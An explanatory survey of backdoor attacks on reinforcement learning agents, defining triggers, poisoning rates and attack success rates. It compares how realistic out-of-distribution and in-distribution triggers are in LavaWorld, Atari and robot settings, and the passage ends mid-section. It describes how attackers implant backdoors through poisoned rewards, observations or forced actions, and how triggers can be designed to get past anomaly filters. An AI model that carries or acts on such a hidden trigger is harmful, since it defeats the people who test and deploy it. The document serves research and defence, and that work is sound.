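# Out-of-distribution triggers in reinforcement learning backdoors, and how realistic they are

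## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to get better scores. A backdoor (or trojan) is a behaviour that an attacker hides in the agent during training. The agent behaves normally until a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wanted.

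Since 2019 researchers have planted backdoors in agents that play Atari games, trade bitcoin in simulation and drive small robots. Many of the triggers are out-of-distribution, meaning that the agent's environment never produces them by itself. Examples include a few odd pixels in the corner of a game screen or a list of readings with every number multiplied by ten. These triggers are convenient to study, but it is much less clear whether anybody could use one against an agent outside a simulator. That depends on what the agent takes in and what the attacker can reach.

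### A robot, a goal and some lava

In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) train agents in LavaWorld, a small test environment simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A robot starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom-right corner. A row or column of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and the position of the lava and the gap changes at random from one episode (one run of the task) to the next. At each time step the robot takes one of three actions: move forward, rotate left or rotate right. Reaching the goal at step $t$ earns a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and everything else earns zero. If $T$ were 100, a robot that reached the goal at step 20 would earn 0.82, and one that reached it at step 80 would earn 0.28.

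The robot's policy is the rule that turns its input into an action, or more often into a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 0.82 twenty steps ahead counts as about 0.67 now.

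The value of a situation, $V$, is the expected return from there if the robot keeps following its policy. $Q$ is the expected return if the robot first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. If rotating left in front of the lava has a $Q$ of 0.6 and $V$ there is 0.4, rotating left has an advantage of $Q - V = 0.2$, and the next training update makes the robot more likely to rotate left there.

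Attackers can use that update to implant a behavior without writing it into the network by hand. They only need to arrange the training experience so that walking into the lava has a high advantage whenever the trigger is present, and the ordinary learning algorithm will reinforce it. In the poisoned copies of LavaWorld, entering lava gives a positive reward and reaching the goal gives none.

### The observation is not the state

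OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an introductory course on reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world. The LavaWorld robot receives only a 7-by-7 window of the squares in front of it, as three layers of numbers that give the type of each square, its colour and some information about the agent. The gap in the lava may lie outside the window, and two grids that differ only behind the robot give it the same input.

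The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent then gets a reward and an observation, whose probability depends on the new state and on the action just taken. In symbols the process is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$:

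- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations that the environment can produce.
- $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of receiving observation $o$ on arriving in $s'$ after action $a$.

Without $\Omega$ and $O$, this is the plain Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state itself. Many papers on backdoors use the plain version and write $s$ for whatever the network reads, which can be misleading. In these papers, poisoning the state of an Atari game means changing pixels in the image sent to the agent, without moving the ball or paddle in the game itself.

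*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines a trigger as an attribute of the agent's observation. Rescaling the numbers in the robot's 7-by-7 window can therefore be a trigger, even though nothing in the world has changed. An arrangement of lava squares meant to set off the backdoor does nothing while it is behind the robot, because the robot can't observe it there. Some triggers also extend over time, since a network with memory can respond to several observations together.

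### What the attacker wants from the policy

An attacker has two aims: the agent should perform normally when the trigger is absent, and it should show the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write them as a pair of approximations. Let $x$ be an observation, $f_\delta(x)$ the same observation with the trigger $\delta$ in it, and $\pi^{cl}$, $\pi^{bd}$ and $\pi^{tar}$ the clean policy, the backdoored policy and the behaviour that the attacker is after. Then

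$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)).$$

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the first study of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, set a looser requirement for normal performance. It requires only that the backdoored agent's expected return in a clean environment stay within a small margin of a normal agent's. Agents with equal returns can still act differently. For example, one LavaWorld robot may go right and then down while another goes down and then right, and both may arrive at the same step. A buyer who checks only scores would miss this difference, but comparing action probabilities might reveal it. Yu and colleagues build their defence on such differences.

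The attacker's chosen behaviour may be a single target action, a different goal (such as entering lava), or random actions that make the agent fail. In LavaWorld, backdoored agents with a convolutional network, a type usually used for images, reached the goal in 99% of clean episodes and entered lava in 98% of triggered ones. These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the method works, because Ashcraft and colleagues report them for models that had learned both tasks. Across a wider set of triggers and settings, only 242 of 450 backdoored LavaWorld models reached 95% on the triggered task.

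A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change to an input that makes a neural network go wrong. The attacker computes an adversarial example for a finished model, often from the model's gradients, to exploit a weakness that ordinary training left there. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness, and the trigger should not affect an honestly trained agent. Kiourti and colleagues explicitly require a normal policy to earn about the same return with the trigger as without it. If the normal policy also collapsed, the trigger would only have exposed an existing weakness. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since some attackers use gradients to design their triggers before training them into the agent.

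### Access in training and access at deployment

To plant the backdoor, an attacker needs some hold on training. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish two cases.

Their strong attacker is an outside trainer, hired by a client who lacks the hardware or the environment to train an agent. The trainer can alter the observations, the rewards and even the actions during training. Control over actions is useful because a policy that almost never rotates left in some situation would rarely discover that rotating left now earns a reward. So the strong attacker forces the target action on half of the poisoned observations and rewards it with +1, and forces some other action on the other half and punishes it with −1.

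The weak attacker only supplies a tampered environment, while the client runs the training and can watch it. This attacker changes observations and rewards, but sets the reward to +1 or −1 only after seeing which action the agent takes.

Later work assumes attackers with both more and less access than these categories describe. Kiourti's strong attacker could not change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm, whereas Yu and colleagues assume complete control over the training process. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes an attacker who leaves the agent's actions alone but has access to the training machine, and so can read whole episodes after they finish and rewrite observations and rewards before the agent learns from them. By 2026 the same group regarded that much access as unrealistic. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes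 an attacker who only publishes a simulator and cannot see or change the rewards.

The Daze attack works without using rewards. The simulator occasionally inserts the trigger into the observation. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator returns the normal observation and the episode continues. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions do badly in almost any task worth training for, so the agent learns that it does better by taking the target action when the trigger appears. This attacker has less control over rewards than Kiourti's weak attacker, but it can override the agent's actions, which Kiourti's weak attacker cannot do.

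An attacker's stated access can also differ from the access the attack actually uses. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who only inserts trigger images into a small part of the training data. However, its training procedure also optimises a separate objective for the target action on the poisoned samples, which looks more like the work of an outside trainer than of someone who tampers with data.

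The attacker doesn't need to keep any of this access after training ends. A contractor who trains the lava robot controls everything during training, then hands over the network and goes home. After that, control over rewards no longer matters, and the attack depends on whether the trigger can be made to appear in the robot's observations. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) makes the same division in its notation, which represents a backdoor attack as a pair consisting of a policy that performs nearly optimally and a separate trigger that perturbs the system or its observations at run time.

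An attacker can try to deliver the trigger in several ways:

- Interception: the attacker alters the observation after the sensor has produced it and before the network reads it. The LavaWorld trigger needs this, since it adds a constant to the robot's input or multiplies the input by one. Ashcraft and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for most deployed systems.
- A physical object: Huang and colleagues lay a printed patch on the floor in front of a wheeled robot. The patch changes the camera image, but the robot also steers by LiDAR (laser distance readings), which their attacker cannot control.
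- Conduct: in *BACKDOORL* (2021), which deals with two-player contests, the opponent sets off the backdoor through its own moves and never touches the victim's input.

An attacker's access during training and access at deployment vary independently, and the literature has paid far more attention to training access. In the SleeperNets paper, for example, Rathbun and colleagues compare five attacks by whether they need to alter observations, actions or rewards in training, whether they need access to the victim's environment, and whether they need full control of training. The comparison does not cover how the trigger reaches the trained agent.

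### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers report three figures. The poisoning rate is the share of training observations that the attacker alters. Clean performance is the agent's return or success rate without the trigger, ideally reported alongside the same figure for an agent with no backdoor. The attack success rate is how often, or with what probability, the agent shows the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present.

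Poisoning rates range widely. Kiourti and colleagues' 2019 attack succeeded after poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Among the 2026 attacks, Daze used 1% on simulated robot bodies, plus a smaller share of "dazed" steps not included in that rate, and Huang and colleagues used 5%. In LavaWorld, two of every ten training environments carried the trigger. A low rate matters most when the victim is watching the training, so an outside trainer whom nobody is watching has less reason to keep it low.

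Attack success rates are harder to compare because each paper measures them differently. For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues record a normal episode, add the trigger to every observation in it and compute the probability that the agent takes the target action. An agent with continuous controls never hits a target exactly, so the Daze experiments count an action as a success if every component is within 0.2 of the target. Huang and colleagues count whole trials in which the real robot carries out the target behaviour after seeing the patch.

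In an example with invented numbers, an attacker alters 2,000 of a lava robot's 1,000,000 training observations, a poisoning rate of 0.2%. In 200 clean episodes each, the backdoored robot reaches the goal 194 times and one without the backdoor reaches it 196 times, so their clean performance is 97% and 98%, respectively. The target action is "move forward", and the policy picks it with an average probability of 0.93 on triggered observations, so the attack success rate is 93%.

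If the robot is facing lava on the next square, one forward move is enough to cause the damage, and 93% is a fair summary. If the attacker needs ten forward moves in a row, and each succeeds independently, the chance is $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%. A normal robot might also move forward 60% of the time on the same triggered observations, in which case the backdoor accounts for only 33 of the 93 percentage points. Kiourti and colleagues avoid crediting the backdoor with the full 93% by counting how often a normal agent takes the target action too.

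The 93% also applies only when the trigger is present, because the evaluator wrote it into the input. If the attacker got the trigger in front of the deployed robot on one attempt in ten, each attempt would have a 9.3% chance of producing the forward move through the backdoor.

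## When is a trigger out of distribution?

An evaluator can give an agent's network any input of the right shape and get an action back, but the environment produces only some of those inputs. Researchers have distinguished these from out-of-distribution inputs in several ways, so the same trigger can be out of distribution under one definition but not another.

### What the environment can produce

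In 2021 Ashcraft and Karra distinguished two kinds of trigger using $\Omega$, the set of observations that the environment can produce. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that belong to $\Omega$. They call a pattern in observations outside $\Omega$ a simple trigger, and later papers call it an out-of-distribution trigger.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock tiles out of a wall. If the agent receives the ball's speed, direction and location as numbers, a particular combination of them could serve as an in-distribution trigger, because it can occur in ordinary play. The simple trigger, used on an agent that plays the Atari game Boxing by reading the game's memory, is out of distribution. It multiplies every number in the memory by 10 and keeps the remainder after division by 255. Each result is a legal value, but the game would not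 produce that combination.

For the SleeperNets attack of 2024, Rathbun and colleagues state a similar condition in terms of states. The clean environment's states form a set $S$ inside a larger space $\mathbb{S}$. For a game, $\mathbb{S}$ could be all images of the screen's size, and $S$ the images that the game can show. A trigger function $\delta$ turns each clean state into a triggered one, and $S_p = \delta(S)$ is the set of all triggered states. A purely out-of-distribution trigger satisfies

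$$S_p \cap S = \varnothing.$$

The condition fails if adding the trigger to even one clean state gives another clean state. Rathbun and colleagues need it for their proofs because the attack replaces the normal reward in triggered states, so a state that was both triggered and clean would have two conflicting rewards. They add that in practice an attack can still succeed without it, as long as triggered states are sufficiently rare in the clean environment. For the Daze attack of 2026, Rathbun and colleagues again require that no state be both triggered and clean.

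Both definitions depend on whether an observation can occur in the clean environment. The observations with nonzero probability make up the support of the distribution, and it doesn't matter how probable each one is. An in-distribution trigger can therefore be very common. In Pursuit, another environment that Ashcraft and Karra use, a team of agents has to surround a randomly moving target. Their trigger occurs when the agent is one step away from completing the surround, which happens very often with a competent team.

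Whether a trigger is out of distribution also depends on which environment counts as the clean one. Ashcraft and Karra modified a lava-crossing task from MiniGrid, a library of gridworlds, by adding a short line of three lava squares. Their trigger is the cross or T that appears when the short line meets the main one. They call this trigger in-distribution "by definition", since their modified environment produces it. The original task has only one line of lava, so the same cross would lie outside $\Omega$ there. They acknowledge that researchers could design environments to contain usable triggers. An attacker who has to work with a client's environment can't do this and must find a trigger among the things that environment already produces.

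### What people expect the agent to see

By 2025 the definition had shifted from which inputs are possible to which are expected. Ashcraft and colleagues describe an out-of-distribution trigger as a valid input that falls outside the expected or actual distribution of training, test or deployment data.

An observation that the environment could produce, but has not produced in a million episodes, is "expected" but not "seen", so it belongs to $\Omega$ but appears in nobody's records. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that the records also depend on the agent, because each action affects what the agent observes next. In LavaWorld, a robot that moves at random spends a lot of time facing walls and wandering into corners. A trained robot heads for the gap in the lava and may never see some of those corners. $\Omega$ covers both robots' observations, while the trained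 robot's data covers much less. For a backdoored agent, "seen in training" can only refer to the clean part of the training, since the attacker put the trigger into the rest.

Another definition is based on frequency. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a sensory shift as a change in the probability of transitions between development and run time. By this definition, an attacker who built the same rare lava pattern in front of a robot every morning would cause a shift, even though the pattern was always possible. The paper also describes determining what is in or out of distribution in reinforcement learning as challenging.

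*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) defines in-distribution triggers more strictly than Ashcraft and Karra do on rarity, but more loosely on possibility. The triggers must fall within the environment's anticipated distribution and rely on conditions that are exceedingly rare in nature but that an attacker can deliberately create. The Pursuit trigger would not be rare enough to qualify.

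Vyas and colleagues use the example of a missing tile in Breakout, where tiles disappear constantly and a frame with a gap in the wall looks ordinary. They write that this particular gap could plausibly occur in the game's observation space but is not practically possible under the game's mechanics. They don't explain which mechanic prevents it. A gap deep inside an otherwise whole wall, for example, would be impossible because the ball would have to pass through the tiles in front.

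The missing tile is in distribution by its own paper's standard but out of distribution by the 2021 definition, because the game cannot produce it. Reading "not practically possible" as "extremely unlikely" would put the tile just inside $\Omega$, but that is a generous reading. The paper's looser standard suits the trigger's purpose, which is to get past a defence that filters out strange-looking images. The trigger only has to look right to do that.

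A stricter idea of plausibility is older. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, put a backdoor into a simulated self-driving car that had learned to smooth out traffic jams on a circular road. The triggers are combinations of the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and each must respect the physics of traffic. If $v_i^{\text{adv}}$ and $d_i^{\text{adv}}$ are the speed and position of the attacker's car, and $d_{i-1}$ is the position of the car in front of it, the constraints are

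$$P\big(0 \le v_i^{\text{adv}} < v^{\max}\big) > 1 - \delta^v, \qquad P\big(d_{i-1} - d_i^{\text{adv}} \ge \Delta d^{\min}\big) > 1 - \delta^d.$$

Here $v^{\max}$ is the highest speed that cars can reach in free-flowing traffic, $\Delta d^{\min}$ is the smallest possible distance between two front bumpers, and $\delta^v$ and $\delta^d$ are small tolerances. The constraints are probabilistic because cars and drivers differ. They exclude cars that overlap or drive impossibly fast. Wang and colleagues also choose trigger values close to genuine ones. A combination of speed and distance could satisfy both inequalities and still never occur, for example because the trained car always keeps a longer gap at that speed.

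### A ladder of plausibility

These definitions are easier to compare as the rungs of a ladder, starting with the weakest requirement:

1. Valid network input: the observation has the right shape and the right kind of numbers.
2. Plausible appearance: somebody who looked at this one observation would take it for genuine.
3. Reachable observation: the environment's own dynamics can lead to it from a starting state.
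4. Non-negligible probability: it occurs often enough in the clean environment that a realistic amount of testing or use would turn it up.

The second rung is a judgement about how a trigger looks, so the order isn't perfect. For example, a glitch in a real sensor is reachable but still looks wrong.

The original LavaWorld trigger stands on the bottom rung. It replaces the robot's observation $o$, a block of small whole numbers, with

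$$(a\,o + b) \bmod 256.$$

Ashcraft and colleagues either set $a = 1$ and draw $b$ from 20 to 200, or set $b = 0$ and draw $a$ from 10 to 24. The remainder keeps the numbers from growing too large. If lava has the code 9, then with $a = 1$ and $b = 100$ the network receives every lava square as 109. This code has no assigned meaning, but the network can still process it because it is a number like any other code.

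The attacker's reward rule is defined for out-of-distribution triggers. If $\bar\Omega$ is the enlarged set of observations in the poisoned environment, the robot gets the attacker's reward only for observations in $\bar\Omega \setminus \Omega$, which the clean environment cannot produce. Ashcraft and colleagues also cite this rule for two environments with in-distribution triggers, where it doesn't fit. Those triggers belong to $\Omega$, so the rule, taken literally, would never give the attacker's reward. Their code presumably looks for the trigger pattern instead.

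The missing tile reaches the second rung. The trigger in Randomized LavaWorld, which places ten separate lava squares at random on an 11-by-11 grid, reaches the third. It is five lava squares in the shape of a plus sign, with the four corners around it empty.

Whether the cross also reaches the top rung takes some arithmetic. Assume that the outer ring of the grid is wall, which leaves 81 squares, and that the lava falls uniformly on the 79 of them that are neither the start nor the goal. The probability that five particular squares are all lava is

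$$\frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6}{79 \cdot 78 \cdot 77 \cdot 76 \cdot 75} \approx 0.000011.$$

The four corners are then empty about 75% of the time, and the cross fits into the grid in 49 places, so the total probability is about 0.0004, or one episode in 2,400. Some of these crosses would lie outside the robot's field of view.

| | Rescaled LavaWorld observation | Missing Breakout tile | Lava cross in Randomized LavaWorld |
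|---|---|---|---|
| Valid network input | yes | yes | yes |
| Plausible appearance | no | yes | yes |
| Reachable observation | no | no | yes |
| Non-negligible probability | no | no | yes in a long trial, doubtful in a short one |

### How rare a possible pattern can be

Colorful Memory, another of Ashcraft and colleagues' environments, shows how far apart the top two rungs can be. The agent starts in a room containing either a key or a ball. It walks down a corridor, finds a key and a ball at the far end, and has to choose the one that matches. Every wall square takes one of six colours at random in each episode. One trigger is a particular colouring of nine squares at the far end of the corridor, and another is a particular colouring of three in the starting room.

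If the colours are uniform and independent, nine squares have $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ possible colourings. In a million clean episodes, a given one appears

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}077{,}696} \approx 0.1$$

times on average. Three squares have only $6^3 = 216$ colourings, so a given one appears about 4,630 times in a million episodes.

Both triggers belong to $\Omega$ and are in distribution under the 2021 definition, but they are very different for a buyer. In a trial of 100 episodes, the three-square pattern appears at least once with probability $1 - (215/216)^{100}$, or about 37%. For the nine-square pattern, the probability is about 1 in 100,000. The three-square backdoor would also reduce the agent's success rate in clean episodes by up to 1/216, just under half a percent, which a buyer would struggle to distinguish from ordinary failures.

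It is harder to say whether the nine-square pattern belongs to the data "actually seen". Training for Colorful Memory took hundreds of millions of frames. If an episode lasts 20 frames on average, 200 million frames make 10 million episodes. In a clean run of that length, the pattern would appear about once on average, with a 37% chance that it would not appear at all. Two clean runs could therefore differ on whether the same trigger is out of distribution.

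These figures also assume that the agent reacts only to the exact pattern. Ashcraft and colleagues found that poisoned agents often showed the backdoor behaviour when the walls merely resembled the trigger, and they had to add near-miss patterns to the clean training to reduce this. For nine squares, one colouring matches the trigger exactly, 45 differ from it in one square and 900 differ in two. An agent that reacted to all 946 would misbehave about 94 times in a million clean episodes, compared with 0.1 times for an agent that reacted only to the exact pattern. The probability of natural activation therefore depends on all the patterns that set off the backdoor, and there may be many more of these than the attacker intended.

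### Exact positions have zero probability

Counting patterns works in a grid because a grid has finitely many of them. In Ashcraft and colleagues' fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives towards a green circle and away from a red one while teal blocks move at random. LiDAR gives the robot the angle and distance of everything around it. The trigger is two blocks at set angles from the robot, each at a distance of 0.5.

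Angles and distances vary continuously, so the probability that two wandering blocks stand at exactly those positions is zero. The same is true of every other exact arrangement, including those the robot regularly encounters. If a trigger needed a nonzero probability to count as in-distribution, no exact arrangement of blocks would qualify.

The usual fix in mathematics is to count a point as part of the support if every region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. Suppose each block may be up to 5 degrees away from its intended angle, and that blocks at the right distance are equally likely to be in any direction. Each block then has a $10/360 = 1/36$ chance of being in a given place. Either block can take either place, so the probability that both places are filled is $2 \times (1/36)^2 = 1/648$. With a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, it is $1/2592$. The probability shrinks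 with the tolerance but stays above zero for any tolerance above zero, so the arrangement is in the support.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues used triggers that are ranges of positions and speeds, defined by inequalities. The backdoor activates whenever the traffic enters the range. This is easier for the attacker, who could hardly hold a car at an exact speed and distance. It also means that how often a trigger occurs naturally depends on how wide the attacker makes the range.

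### When each frame is possible but the sequence is not

There is a standard fix for continuous spaces, but triggers that unfold over time are harder to classify. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu et al., 2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which occupy a single observation, from sequential ones, which extend over several time steps. An instant trigger might be a small patch of pixels, and a sequential one might be four particular moves in a row by an opponent. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) points out that triggers made of an opponent's moves are stealthy because a defender has to recognise subtle patterns across many steps. Each observation in such a trigger may be ordinary on its own.

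A sequential trigger can be possible in the clean environment. One trigger in Colorful Memory combines the three squares at the start with the nine at the end of the corridor, so the agent has to remember the first pattern when it reaches the second. The clean environment produces this combination with a probability of 1 in $6^{12}$, or about 1 in 2.2 billion.

The blocks in Modified Safety Gymnasium are a less clear case. To activate the trigger, Ashcraft and colleagues control two blocks to keep them at fixed angles and a fixed distance from the robot as it drives. Any one frame could occur naturally, but blocks moving at random would hardly ever stay on each side of the robot as it crosses the room.

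*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly, such as the rescaled LavaWorld input, changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics. The escorting blocks are a semantic anomaly even though each observation belongs to $\Omega$. A lava cross that someone lays out before the episode starts is neither, because the environment and the sensor both work as usual once it starts.

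Detecting anomalies of this second kind requires comparing observations over time. One of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues test learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off. They recommend it for changes in the dynamics that leave individual states looking plausible. One of their test cases is a delay, in which every observation is genuine but arrives late. In a simulated moon-landing task, several of their detectors identified altered observations accurately, but delays remained difficult to detect.

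Even a check on each transition could miss the escort, because it isn't unusual for a block to drift slightly left when the robot does. Only a long run of such coincidences is unusual. In the invented example, suppose the two blocks are in place with probability 1/648 and, once there, stay in place for each following frame with probability 0.5. The probability that they are in place for ten frames in a row is then $0.5^9/648$, or about 3 in a million. For 100 frames it is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$.

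Ashcraft and colleagues recognise the problem. They argue that a trigger is in distribution if its whole time series has a probability greater than zero. The 100-frame escort would meet that criterion, although nobody would ever see it happen by chance. They are unsure about triggers with zero probability. If the individual states are possible but the sequence is not, they say they cannot claim with certainty that the trigger is in distribution. Elsewhere in the paper, they admit that the concept is "not rigorously established or analyzed".

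The missing Breakout tile may have the same problem. The attack inserts the trigger at intervals, but a knocked-out tile does not come back on its own. If the tile vanishes in one frame and returns in a later one, the sequence breaks the rules of the game even if each frame looks normal. This matters if the agent takes several recent frames as input, as many Atari agents do.

For the blocks, Ashcraft and colleagues' second answer is that their networks have no memory and read one observation at a time, so they cannot react to an impossible sequence. This is a good answer as far as the network's input goes, but it does not make the attack any more natural. The robot needs many steps to drive to the red circle, and without memory it reverts to normal behaviour as soon as the blocks move out of place. The attacker therefore has to keep the blocks beside the robot for most of the journey. Anybody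 watching the robot or logging its observations would see the whole improbable sequence.

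## Why did the early studies use triggers the environment never produces?

Backdoor research began with image classifiers, where a small patch of odd pixels worked well as a trigger. In 2019 Kiourti and colleagues used the same kind of patch against agents that play Atari games, which made their experiments easy to run and interpret. In 2024 Rathbun and colleagues based a mathematical proof on the assumption that the clean environment never produces the trigger. Most of the reasons for these choices concern training and measurement rather than how likely an attacker is to be able to deliver the trigger later.

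### From digits and stop signs to Atari

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in two kinds of classifier. One kind read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one version, each triggered digit got the label of the next digit up, so a 3 was labelled as a 4. The network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

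They deliberately chose a trigger that was absent from the clean data. They had checked beforehand that the bottom right corner is dark in every clean image, so that no genuine digit would set off the backdoor.

The other kind of classifier sorted American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the lower part of the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them into the training images by computer and scaled them to the sign, but couldn't tilt them to match its angle. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stop signs that had a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign is weak evidence,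 but it tested whether a trigger designed on a computer could work as a physical object.

*BadNets* thus contained a trigger that anybody could stick on a sign and another that is hard to make outside a computer. As Ashcraft and colleagues point out, a real attacker may be unable to produce the MNIST pattern by hand on paper. Atari research took over the pixels. Kiourti and colleagues write the trigger into an image $s$ with the formula

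$$\tilde{s}_{i,j} = (1 - \lambda_{i,j})\, s_{i,j} + \lambda_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j}.$$

Here $i,j$ are the coordinates of a pixel, $\Delta$ is the pattern and $\lambda$ is a mask. A pixel keeps its old value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. A mask value in between would blend the two. Kiourti and colleagues set the mask to 1 in a 3-by-3 block in the upper left corner of the last frame the agent reads, and to 0 everywhere else. The pattern is a single shade that stands out against the background. If the corner is black and the shade is 200, nine pixels change from 0 to 200. Kiourti and colleagues took the formula from Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors in image classifiers.

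Recent papers still use patch triggers. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) proposes, among other attacks, one that alters an agent's weights after honest training, and defines its trigger by a pattern and a mask. *PNAct* (2025), an attack on agents trained under safety constraints, describes triggers as anomalous elements that the attacker adds to a state, such as a coloured patch. In 2026 Yu and colleagues illustrated an instant trigger with a 3-by-3 patch in the upper left corner. Huang and colleagues designed their printed patch for a real robot with a camera in mind from the start.

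### What the patch was good for

A patch that the game never draws cannot appear by chance while the victim tests the agent. Gu and colleagues give this reason for their digits. Ashcraft and colleagues describe it as a general strategy, in which the attacker makes sure that nobody sees the trigger until the attacker adds it. Kiourti and colleagues don't give this reason for their patch, so it is an inference in their case, but their results are consistent with it. In clean games of Breakout, their backdoored agents went through 621 to 741 states on average before losing a life, depending on the attack, compared with 613 for a normal agent. The standard deviations were between 364 and 549 states, so these averages would reveal only frequent misfires.

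However, an attacker who uses a patch has to insert it to set off the backdoor. Ashcraft and colleagues note that a naturally occurring trigger can spare the attacker some work, because the environment may set off the backdoor without any help.

The reason that Kiourti and colleagues do state is the need to tell a backdoor from an existing weakness, hence their requirement that the trigger barely affect a normal agent. If $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E})$ is the expected return of a normally trained policy in the clean environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ is the environment with the trigger in it, the requirement is

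$$\big|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})\big| < \epsilon_2$$

for some small $\epsilon_2$. The Breakout agents pass this test comfortably. With the patch in every state, the normal agent lasted 723 states on average, which is no worse than without it. The backdoored agents lasted between 20 and 26. About 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so the backdoored agents typically lost a life at the first ball they had to return.

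The patch passes because it is small and covers nothing important, but an out-of-distribution trigger won't always pass. Gu and colleagues' yellow square lowered even a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% on traffic signs, and from 88.3% to 72.6% on speed-limit signs. The corresponding backdoored network, which they trained to give random wrong labels, scored 1.3% on signs with the square, so about 8 percentage points of its drop in accuracy would have happened without a backdoor.

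The LavaWorld trigger has a more serious version of the same problem because it changes every number the robot receives. Ashcraft and colleagues report no results for normal robots with this trigger. A normal robot that can no longer recognise lava might also walk into it, so the backdoor may not account for all of the 98% success rate in triggered episodes.

Ease of learning is another likely reason. Ashcraft and colleagues say in general terms that models learn out-of-distribution triggers easily, whereas Kiourti and colleagues only imply it by choosing a fixed position and a clearly visible shade. Gu and colleagues found some direct evidence in their digit network, where some of the first-layer filters, small grids of weights that respond to local features such as edges, specifically detected the trigger. The traffic-sign networks, which were given stickers at many sizes and angles, had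 no such filters in the first layer, but individual neurons near the end of the network responded to the sticker.

These findings suggest that a trigger is easy to learn when it always looks the same and appears in the same place. Kiourti and colleagues also had to poison more states when they made the patch smaller, so size matters too. Novelty alone does not make a trigger easy to learn. In Ashcraft and colleagues' experiments, rescaled inputs in LavaWorld failed much more often to produce a working backdoor than the natural arrangement of blocks in Modified Safety Gymnasium, although the two tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

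A patch is easy to insert in a simulator, as the training procedures in these papers show, although none of the papers gives this as the reason for choosing one. In Kiourti and colleagues' training loop, a function writes the patch into the game's state at regular intervals, before the agent acts. The same function can write the patch during testing. The patch goes in the upper left corner, which every screen has, so the researchers always know that the agent has received the trigger, and they can set the poisoning rate exactly.

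Natural triggers take more work than out-of-distribution ones. In Randomized LavaWorld, Ashcraft and colleagues had to place the lava cross in or near the robot's field of view. They also had to check in each episode whether the robot had seen it, because a robot that reached the goal without seeing the cross had behaved correctly.

Rathbun and colleagues say they also used simple triggers to compare their attack fairly with TrojDRL and a later attack called BadRL. BadRL can tune its trigger to the agent's network, but this requires access to the network's gradients and to the victim's environment. They therefore gave all three attacks the same handmade triggers, so that differences in the results would come from how each attack changes the rewards. They acknowledge that they did not study how effective the trigger pattern itself is. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but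 the results provide little evidence about which triggers an attacker should use.

### Two rewards for one observation

Rathbun and colleagues' proof requires $S_p \cap S = \varnothing$, so that the attacker's reward and the task's reward never apply to the same state.

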